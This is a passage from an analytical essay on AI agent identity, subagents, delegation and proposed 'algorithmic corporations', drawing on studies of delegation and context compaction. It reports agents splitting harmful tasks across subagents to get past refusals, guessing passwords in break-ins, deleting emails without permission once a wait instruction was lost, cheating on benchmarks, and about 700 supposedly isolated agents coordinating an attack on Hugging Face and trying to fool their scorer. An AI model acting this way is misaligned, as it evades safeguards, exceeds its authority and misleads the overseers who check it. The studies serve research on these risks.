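Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI's act to a human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. An investigator can establish thin identity without settling how many agents there were. If all eighteen Claudes were working for the householder, the investigator can trace their acts to him whether they were one agent or eighteen. The same goes for the pump maker and its seal subagents. Tracing an act to someone doesn't show that he should be held liable for it, but a court then knows whose conduct to examine.

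They argue that thin identity is not enough. If a Wal-Mart employee murdered somebody, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, since the employee knew what he was planning and could most easily have stopped. People use AI agents so that they don't have to check every decision, and they can't prevent harm they have no practical way to foresee. The comparison shows why it would be useful to deter the AI itself, but not that this is possible. The employee has years of freedom to lose, whereas the seal subagent would have vanished in ten minutes anyway.

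### A subagent is not a small subsidiary

The four tests that judges apply to subsidiaries give a mixed answer for the seal subagent too.

The orchestrator has more *control* over the subagent than most parent companies have over a subsidiary, because it chooses the subagent's model and tools and writes its instructions. But it uses this control mainly at the start. An orchestrator like Ruan and colleagues' then waits for a report, whereas the pump maker can telephone its manager in Lisbon every morning or send an auditor.

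The subagent only partly shares the orchestrator's purpose. It is trying to find a price, and may not know that the firm wants to save money or keep a supplier's goodwill.

A subagent has no separate assets, since the computing time and passwords it uses belong to others. This is its most important legal difference from a subsidiary. It has no corporate veil to pierce, so the supplier can only pursue the people and companies behind it.

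The subagent makes some *separate decisions*. Within its hundred steps it chooses which pages to open and which prices to believe, and nobody told it to guess a password. By that test, which mattered most for subsidiaries, it is a small agent inside a larger one, as N.A.A.C. may have been inside Cape. But N.A.A.C. lasted for years and employed people who did not work for Cape. If the subagent runs on the same model as the orchestrator, its judgments are separate mainly because it has read different text.

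The orchestrator and its subagents might together form a group agent, but one more like Hobbes's commonwealth than Pettit's party. The orchestrator alone decides what the system will do, and the subagents carry out their tasks, so Pettit would barely count the system as a group agent.

Whether a subagent counts as a part may also depend on the people who run the system. Xie (2026) points out in *Dalek* that when an agent writes a program, arrangements outside the agent usually determine whether the program becomes part of it or is just something it produced. The same seems true of subagents. If the pump maker's engineers save the Polish searcher's set-up and use it every month, the searcher starts to look like a department rather than the temporary worker it would resemble if they deleted it. Xie adds that an agent's offspring can outlive its parent only if it has its own running process.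 A subagent that stops when the orchestrator stops cannot do this, though a subsidiary can survive its parent company's collapse.

### Does the parent's knowledge reach the subagent?

If a subagent were part of the orchestrator as a hand is part of a person, the two would work from the same information. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested how well information passes between them. They asked four models for lists of facts, such as when five books came out or how fast four economies grew. Some facts dated from before the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends, and others from after. In some set-ups, a single agent answered from memory or searched the web itself. In the others, an orchestrator was allowed or required to delegate items to subagents. The subagents ran on the same model but had separate working text, and returned only their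 final answers.

| Set-up | Correct, facts from before the cutoff | Correct, facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent that searches | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Delegation made little difference to accuracy when the model might have been able to answer without searching, but lowered it by about ten percentage points when the model couldn't. The largest drop was for GPT-5 on growth rates for 2025, from 89% when it searched for itself to 43% when it could delegate and 35% when it had to delegate. A shortage of searches probably doesn't explain this, because for five books, a single agent could make ten searches, while an orchestrator could start ten subagents with two searches each.

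The transcripts show errors both in what orchestrators told subagents and in how subagents' findings were reported and used. One orchestrator, which didn't know the new novel *The Calamity Club*, told its subagent to look for a film. Another told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The subagent didn't mention the block, so the orchestrator sent more requests that ran into it. A third orchestrator misremembered a novel's date and rejected the correct one its subagent had looked up, although both ran on the same model. When the researchers instructed subagents to report such failures, results improved only a little.

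Delegation works better in some other settings. Ruan and colleagues' system, running on Gemini 3 Flash, solved 80% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, compared with 66% for the best rival system on the same model. They credit this partly to giving each subagent carefully chosen context, although the rival systems differed in other ways. Ding and colleagues tested eight models on 166 office tasks and found that delegation made most of the open models faster and more successful but more expensive, while it made the closed models slower, less successful and more expensive.

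Knowledge can reach a subagent only if the orchestrator identifies what the subagent needs and writes it down. By Rovane's standard, the two are one agent only to a limited degree, because neither can take account of what the other has left out.

### Does the parent's restraint reach the subagent?

An orchestrator that would refuse a harmful request may still pass pieces of it to a subagent that doesn't see the whole request. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful tasks. Each model worked first alone, then as both orchestrator and subagent in separate instances. The subagent saw only what the orchestrator sent it. All figures are percentages of the 49 tasks.

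| Model | Alone: refused | Orchestrator: refused | Orchestrator: passed on the harmful aim | Alone: fully complied | Subagent: fully carried out its instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 | 71 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55 | 57 | 16 | 24 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 35 | 2 | 24 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 29 | 2 | 22 | 37 |
| Qwen3-Max | 57 | 18 | 31 | 14 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | 10 | 65 | 31 | 78 |

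Qwen and DeepSeek did far worse with delegation, while Claude and Kimi did better. Claude improved because its orchestrators refused more often and rarely passed on a harmful goal. Kimi's improvement amounts to only two tasks.

Ying and colleagues attribute the increases to the delegation structure, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The orchestrators' instructions pressured them to complete the task, and the models working alone don't seem to have had this pressure. The last column is also hard to interpret, because it records whether a subagent fully carried out the instruction it received. GPT-5's orchestrators had removed the harmful aim from most of the tasks they passed on, so some of the instructions its subagents carried out may have been harmless. The evidence against DeepSeek is stronger, since its orchestrators passed on the harmful aim in 65% of tasks.

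Even with these doubts, the results count against treating every instance of a model as one agent with a settled attitude to harmful requests. Qwen refused 57% of the tasks when it was alone and 18% when it could delegate them. The results also show a danger in judging each instance separately, because an orchestrator could divide a harmful job so finely that no subagent does anything that looks wrong by itself.

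### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose that the law leave the task of counting AI agents to a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. AIs would run it, but humans would own it and would have to disclose their ownership.

An AI manager would hold a secret digital key that let it spend the A-corp's money or sign contracts for it. The manager could also issue limited certificates to other AIs. In the router story, one Claude might get a certificate to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might get one to spend up to $100. A bank or shop wouldn't need to know whether it was dealing with the same AI as yesterday, because it could check the certificate against a public register in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a website is genuine.

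Anything an AI did with a valid certificate would be the A-corp's act. An A-corp could not say that a subagent had acted outside its job, as an ordinary company sometimes can about an employee, because the law would not recognise any AI apart from the A-corp. An investigator could trace the certificate back to the manager's key, and from there to the owners. A subagent would be part of the A-corp whenever it used the A-corp's certificate, even if another company had made its model.

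This would work well for payments and contracts, but not for the break-ins in either story. If no certificate is shown, the A-corp has legally done nothing. An intruder wouldn't show one, and a router that still has its factory password doesn't check for one. Arbel and colleagues recognise that voluntary registration wouldn't protect strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle. They would eventually require AIs to act in public only through A-corps, and businesses to check certificates. Such a law would give the Polish supplier another complaint against the intruder, but wouldn't help the supplier identify the intruder.

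### Would scarce resources sort AIs by their goals?

The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would also solve thick identity, without anybody needing to know what the AIs' goals are. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever an AI's goals are, it needs money and computing power to achieve them. Without computing power it can't run at all.
2. The A-corp holds these resources. If a manager gives broad powers to an AI with other goals, that AI may spend them, and the manager can't go to court because the law doesn't recognise it.
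3. Managers will therefore give broad powers only to AIs that they are confident share their goals. They may give others narrow powers, and perhaps pay them by letting them use some of the A-corp's resources.
4. Managers will sometimes misjudge. Badly divided A-corps will waste their resources and fail, so the survivors will mostly be those that pursue coherent goals.
5. A surviving A-corp will take care not to harm people, because paying damages would leave it with less to spend on its goals.

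For example, suppose a Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul holds the key, and another Claude, told to book one to Copenhagen, asks for a share of its powers. The first might let the second only compare taxi fares to the airport. An A-corp could work this way even if most of its subagents didn't share its goals, just as a firm can employ stock clerks who don't care about its mission.

Much of this argument is plausible, since ordinary firms also fail when their managers trust the wrong people. But it assumes that managers care what happens to the A-corp later. If the seal orchestrator wants only to report a price this afternoon, a fine that ruins the A-corp next year won't frustrate that goal. The argument works only if managers have long-term goals, or goals that pass reliably from one instance to the next.

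Managers would also have to judge other AIs' goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a Claude that doesn't mind which copy helps the user could trust exact copies of itself. But their flight example shows that a subagent stops being an exact copy as soon as it receives its own instruction. Orchestrators also differ from models working alone, which suggests that a change of role can matter a great deal even when the weights are the same.

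If managers misjudge, Arbel and colleagues rely on selection, which removes A-corps that run out of money. But the A-corps that run out of money are not always the ones that break the law, and an undetected fraud would help an A-corp survive. Selection also comes too late for the first victims. If an A-corp with 100,000 does 2 million of damage, its victim is in the same position as the hospital flooded by the pump maker's Portuguese subsidiary. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability at first, but they want courts to pierce the veil readily and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

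An AI could also set up a new A-corp for every risky job. They answer that registration fees and the need for capital would discourage this. Ordinary companies face such costs too, and Cape still found it worthwhile to sell its asbestos through subsidiaries. They also concede in a footnote that owners who disliked an AI's private goals could withdraw all the A-corp's money and close it. The owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to let its AIs spend part of the earnings on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But then the AIs' incentive to behave well would depend on the owner's willingness to pay.

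### Objections and replies

Some critics will say that the proposal treats AIs as if they had human desires and fears. Arbel and colleagues reply that it depends only on how AIs behave. An AI that changes its plan when one route becomes more expensive will also respond to a legal penalty that makes harmful routes more expensive, whether or not it feels anything. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't show that an AI's goals extend beyond its present task.

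Another worry is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to go rogue, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. They reply that an AI with a lawful way to gather resources has less reason to go rogue, and that courts can see and seize what an A-corp owns. Other A-corps that profit from trade would also have an interest in stopping a rogue AI. These points make early betrayal less attractive, but they are less reassuring about an AI that waits until no court or rival can take anything from it.

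Finally, successful A-corps might control much of the economy and leave humans with little power. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, whereas governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. They add that humans would still have the vote and could keep AIs out of critical industries. These safeguards depend on voters and legislators staying independent of the A-corps, and wealthy human-run companies already spend a lot trying to influence both.

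## What carries an AI system's goals from one instance to the next

The case for A-corps works only if an AI's goals last beyond its current task. Suppose the pump maker wants an agent to watch seal prices for a year, and tells it on the first day never to place an order without the purchasing manager's approval. No single instance will run that long, so hundreds may do the work in turn, and the model may change several times. Whether the agent still asks the manager at the end of the year depends on what carries that instruction from one instance to the next.

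### Six carriers

An AI system's goals pass from one instance to the next partly through the model's weights, which give every instance the same trained tendencies. Hiring people from one profession has a roughly similar effect in a firm. But nobody retrains a model each time a manager gives an instruction, so instructions have to reach later instances some other way.

An AI agent's goals could be part of its standing instructions. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), each time an agent's software calls the model, it puts a fixed block of instructions, the system prompt, before the rest of the text it sends. Some developers also publish a constitution, a document that describes the values they want a model to have. Anthropic uses one to train Claude, so it affects the model largely through its weights.

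The other carriers are the notes an agent saves in memory files, the record of the task so far, and the software that calls the model and runs its tools.

| Carrier | When an instance ends | When a new model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The next instance has the same ones | The new model has different ones, though its developer may aim for similar behaviour |
| Constitution | It still works through the weights | The developer has to train the new model on it, and may revise it first |
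| Standing instructions | The software sends them again | The text can stay the same, but the new model may follow it differently |
| Memory files | They remain, but contain only what somebody saved | They remain, but the new model may read them differently |
| Task record | It usually remains in storage, but the next instance may see only a summary | The same |
| Surrounding software | It keeps running | It keeps running, perhaps with changes to suit the new model |

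Unlike the rest, the software can enforce an instruction the model was never given. If the ordering tool requires a code from the manager, the agent can't order seals without her approval, regardless of what is in its notes.

### An agent defined without its model

People often think of an AI agent as a model plus the software that runs it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, think this describes what produces the agent's behaviour now, but not what makes two runs at different times runs of the same agent. They define the persistent agent at time *t* as

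*Pₜ* = (*Iₜ*, *Mₜ*, *Bₜ*)

where *I* is its identity, such as its name, relationships and values, *M* is its lasting memory, including unfinished work, and *B* is its "body", meaning its own code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the computer and the harness, which is the software that calls the model, are all replaceable. The pump maker's agent could therefore switch from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one overnight and still be the same agent.

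Zhao and Zhao require a traceable line of authorised versions of the three parts, rather than requiring them to stay exactly alike, because memory grows and programmers improve code. If only the model changes, the identity and code must stay at the same versions, and the memory must continue from the old one without a reset. This is like deciding whether a firm is the same one by tracing a chain of appointments back to its founders.

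Copying an AI system causes the same problem as fission does for groups. If somebody copies all three parts onto two servers, both copies have the same name, memories and code. Zhao and Zhao therefore add a rule that only one copy at a time may have the authority to continue the agent's work. Before a move, the old copy stops and gives up this authority, and the new copy gets it only after passing checks. The rule determines which copy may order seals, much as a register can determine which half of a split law firm keeps the old registration, but it doesn't show that the other copy is any less a continuation of the original. The rule also depends on cooperation, since a stolen copy with working passwords could ignore it.

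In Zhao and Zhao's tests, an established agent kept its identity, memory, code version and task numbers when they changed its computer, its chat app and, in a single step, both its model and its harness. In a separate study under human supervision, an agent moved from OpenAI's Codex to a system called Muse and back, and all five round trips succeeded. Zhao and Zhao claim only "mechanical continuity" for these moves, and say they haven't shown that the agent behaves the same afterwards.

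The model an agent runs on matters a great deal to whether the agent still pursues its goals. In tests by Ying and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful tasks far more often than GPT-5 did. An agent that moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5 with all its files intact would be the same agent on Zhao and Zhao's definition, but it might do things it used to refuse.

Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, also separates identity from memory and stores them in separate text files. An agent that loses its memory file still has its values and manner, and if it loses its identity file, its memories may help somebody reconstruct that file. But Menon measures continuity by behaviour. An agent is continuous between two times if the probabilities of its responses differ by less than a threshold ε, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities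 is from another.

This can't be what makes it numerically the same agent. Suppose ε is 0.05, and take just the question of whether the seal agent waits for approval:

- If the chance that it waits falls from 90% to 80%, the divergence is about 0.04, so the agent is continuous.
- If the chance then falls from 80% to 70%, the divergence is about 0.03, so the agent is continuous again.
- From 90% to 70%, the divergence is about 0.12, so it is not.

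Unlike identity, this relation isn't transitive. Two separate agents with copies of the same files could also be continuous with each other. Menon says he is concerned with "functional identity", meaning consistent behaviour, values and knowledge, and a behavioural measure makes sense for that purpose.

### One declared identity in three models

A file that describes an agent's identity may have little effect on what the agent does. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested this with sixteen invented identities. Each included a name, a "parent" the agent supposedly descended from, a way of addressing its human collaborator, a mission and some values. They installed every identity in three OpenAI models, kept the code and harness the same, and gave each of the 48 combinations 32 tests.

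The agent had to give one fact at a time in some tests, and in another it had to say in four sentences who it was, where it came from, what it was for and how it addressed its collaborator.

| Fact | Given when asked for directly | Included in the self-portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 48 of 48 | 14 of 48 |
| Parent | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Way of addressing the collaborator | 48 of 48 | 42 of 48 |

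In 39 of the 48 self-portraits, the agent mentioned the name of its software package. The result for parents is less striking than it looks, because "where it came from" is a vague way to ask for a parent. In a follow-up with eight of the identities, asking for the particular facts raised the number of self-portraits with all three from none to seven. But the agents had the facts in their files and mostly left them out until asked for them directly. Similarly, a seal agent might recite the approval rule when asked but not think of it when a bargain comes up.

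The definition that leaves out the model determines which later agent counts as the same one. This benchmark adds a measure of how well an agent lives up to its declared identity. But Zhao and Zhao set up a new agent in each model rather than following one through an upgrade. The three models also belong to one family, and each gave only one response to each test.

Their scores also depend on which model grades the responses. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra graded identical responses, the scores Claude gave averaged 12.5 percentage points lower. Anyone who upgraded the judge along with the agent could mistake a difference of that size for a change in the agent.

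### Eight lives and a short note

A memory file helps the next instance only if it contains what that instance needs. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent has to work out the rules for itself. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent doesn't complete the operation within three moves, everything stops.

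Each attempt, called a "life", earns 0 to 5 marks, the fifth for reaching the goal. Every life has a new layout, so the next player can always use a rule but not a list of moves. The designer of each world could state its rules in a note of at most 300 characters. One of the weaker models reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the designer's note and in 0.6% without it. Agents therefore fail mainly because they don't know the rules, which do fit in a note of that length.

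Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row, using the same layouts in the same order:

- *M*: one agent plays all eight lives and remembers everything.
- *F*: eight agents play one life each, and each agent reads the full record of the earlier lives.
- *C*: eight agents play one life each and receive only a 300-character note, but the writer of the note can read the full record.
- *R*: eight agents play one life each and receive a 300-character note, whose writer has seen only the previous note and its own life.

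Each way differs from the next in one respect, so Liu can split the loss from handing over into three parts:

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

These are the loss from changing the agent, the loss from compressing once, and the additional loss from compressing repeatedly. The scores are averages over the last four lives, when agents have had time to learn.

All six models scored lower when a chain of agents passed notes from one to the next than when a single agent worked alone. GPT-6 Astra, for example, averaged 4.57 marks alone and 4.12 in the chain. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from remembering its earlier lives. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life. For the other two, it did slightly worse.

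Liu ran all four versions for three models, each on the ten worlds where that model's loss was largest. The parts of the loss, in marks, were:

| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Replacing the agent with a fresh one didn't clearly lower scores, and for Astra the fresh agents did slightly better, even though the records left out the earlier agents' reasoning. The estimates are rough because there were only ten worlds per model, and for Terra the data are consistent with a drop of up to 0.84 marks. A firm couldn't run this control, because it can't give a recruit everything her predecessor saw and did. If an AI successor can do as well from a full record as the instance that made it, keeping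 the record matters more for continuing the work than keeping the instance.

Writing each note from the full record recovered 82% of the loss for Astra and 70% for Sol. For Terra it recovered only 40%, and compressing once lost at least as much as compressing repeatedly. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because Liu chose the worlds where the chains had done worst, and some of those chains may have done badly by chance. On all 56 worlds, Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or 61%. Astra recovered 0.45 of 0.54 marks, or 83%, on the 29 worlds where Liu tested it.

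### Why summaries of summaries lose so much

Suppose a lamp blinks in the second life, and something in the fifth life would explain why. An agent that remembers both can work out the rule. If each life passes only notes to the next, the agent can work it out only if someone wrote down the blinking before knowing that it mattered. Liu's title makes the same point, that agents can't hand over what they have not yet understood.

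The notes fit this explanation. When one of Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note kept it 89% of the time, but when a note left a fact out, the next one supplied it only 14% of the time. The loss was also almost zero in worlds that Sol could solve alone within two lives, presumably because one agent could then see enough to write the rule down. It was about one mark in worlds that Sol needed more than four lives to solve or never solved.

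Giving the writer better instructions hardly helped. On the ten worlds where handovers were hardest for Sol, it scored 1.65 with ordinary notes, 1.98 when Liu asked each writer to revise the previous note, and 1.57 when the note had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Raising the limit on the note's length to 1,500 characters helped far more, increasing the score to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations that nobody can explain yet.

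The study is a preprint by a single author, and the code isn't public, so others can't easily check it. The worlds are artificial, the models come from two providers, and Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size occur in real work such as programming. The study is also more about knowledge than goals. All the agents were presumably trying to earn marks, so it doesn't test whether a later agent would keep a commitment it disagreed with.

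Even so, real agents mostly use the method that did worst in Liu's tests. Tirmazi and colleagues report that in Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and similar tools, each compaction builds on the previous summary, although agents often keep the full history in storage. They attribute this to cost. For example, if a session has 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of history and the agent uses Claude Fable 5 to write a fresh summary of 100,000 tokens, reading the history would cost $8 and writing the summary $5. The writing alone would take about 26 minutes.

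This is a good reason not to start again from the full history every time the user asks something, but a weaker objection to doing so whenever the agent has to compact its text anyway, which is closer to what Liu recommends. But a model can't read a history longer than its limit all at once, so for a job that lasts a year, the writer would need a way to search the record.

### What compaction drops

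Liu's agents lost rules that they hadn't worked out. Compaction can also lose instructions that a user has stated plainly.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. They used one AI model to find 269 constraints that users had given before a session was compacted into a summary, and another to check whether the next summary still contained them. The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints, or 24.5% according to a different judge. They dropped about 6% of the requirements for what the program should do, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

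An agent working from a summary may remember to add a login page and forget that it mustn't touch the payment code. Salle and colleagues suggest that the writer of a summary keeps what the agent needs to continue the task. The agent can also rediscover much of what it is building by reading its own files, but the files rarely include what the user wanted it to leave alone. Salle and colleagues didn't measure how often a lost instruction led to a worse result in the sessions they studied.

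In experiments, models were given a task that began with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. Each summary they wrote replaced everything before it. The models were asked to include constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary left out about 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this increase may come from the mix of models, since the GPT models seem to have summarized more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and also dropped more rules. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and Claude 0.51.

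The models' test scores mostly held up, so Salle and colleagues think current benchmarks hide the problem. But the agents began cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules doesn't explain why they cheated. An agent that is already breaking a rule may even be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

### The agent that was told to wait

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show more directly how a lost instruction can change what an agent does. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user said so. After about 100,000 tokens, the software compacted the agent's text, and the user sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions.

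The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the instruction to wait (37%), and in two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). The difference is large, though the sessions were not fully independent because the researchers combined 20 random starting points with five versions of the final message.

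When the user repeated the instruction to wait after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Wang and colleagues describe an example in which the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so the agent might have to weigh the repeated instruction against a summary that described deletion as its job. The next instance may receive the words of a commitment and still not treat it as binding.

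An instruction can also survive in a weaker form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests several ways this might happen when one agent hands work to another. For instance, a summary may turn an order to stop into a caution, or an agent may treat past approval of a similar case as approval for the current one. If the seal agent's rule becomes "the manager usually approves orders", its successor receives a fact about the manager instead of an instruction.

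Wang and colleagues also placed constraints in long conversations and research sessions, where the summaries kept only 17% of them on average, compared with 81% in the real coding sessions. They mostly used smaller open models, and in the main tests they put a single constraint at the start of a long text that was usually about something else. Users in real sessions may repeat what they care about, or give instructions more closely tied to the work.

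Their remedy is to collect the user's constraints separately and attach them to each new summary, which preserved over 90% of them. The pump maker could do much the same by putting the rule about approval in the system prompt. Building the rule into the ordering tool would be safer still. Like an employer's inspections, this would preserve the practice even if the agent doesn't regard the original instruction as a reason for it.

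### Three per cent at each handoff

Small losses add up over a long chain. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use a simple formula for this. If each handoff loses a fraction ε, the fraction lost after *k* handoffs is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 0.03, the loss is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14.1%, after five handoffs, and 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26.3%, after ten. Both the model and the 3% figure are assumptions, and the book lists how such losses build up in real chains as an open question. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses the same arithmetic in a theoretical model where a signal keeps a fixed fraction of its strength at each step unless new evidence enters.

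The formula assumes that every handoff loses the same fraction and that nothing lost ever comes back. Neither assumption fits the experiments very well. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, the first summary dropped about 31% of the rules. At that rate, 97% would have been gone by the tenth summary, but only 64% were. One likely reason is that the models differed so much. A model that drops the rules at once has none left to lose, while one that restates them every time may keep them through many handoffs.

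In Liu's chains, a note lost about 11% of the facts in the one before it. At that rate, only 44% of the facts in the first note would have survived seven handoffs if nothing had replaced them. But each agent also learned something from its own life, so the share of a world's facts that Sol's notes stated correctly rose from 30% after the first life to about 50% by the fifth and then stayed there. The purchasing manager's instruction is more like the rules against cheating. A later instance won't learn from seal prices that it has to ask her, so once the instruction is gone, the agent can recover it only from a stored record or from the manager.

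The same difficulty arises when several agents pass work from one to the next. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which three agents, playing an engineer, an advertising designer and a product manager, turn a report on an experiment into an advertisement. The researchers suspect that the meaning drifts because the later agents can't check the original report.

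### A message board shared by 1,200 agents

Agents can also pass on information through a record that no single agent controls. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had shared a message board for several days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents that started later took up projects already under way, and one newcomer became the designated successor of the agent that had set up the board. Plans and findings passed between agents, but this is weak evidence that a goal outlasted the agents that held it. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and already shared the aim of fooling the system that scored them, so they didn't need to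 inherit it. The founder was also still running when its successor arrived, and the effort wound down after many of the agents' runs had ended.
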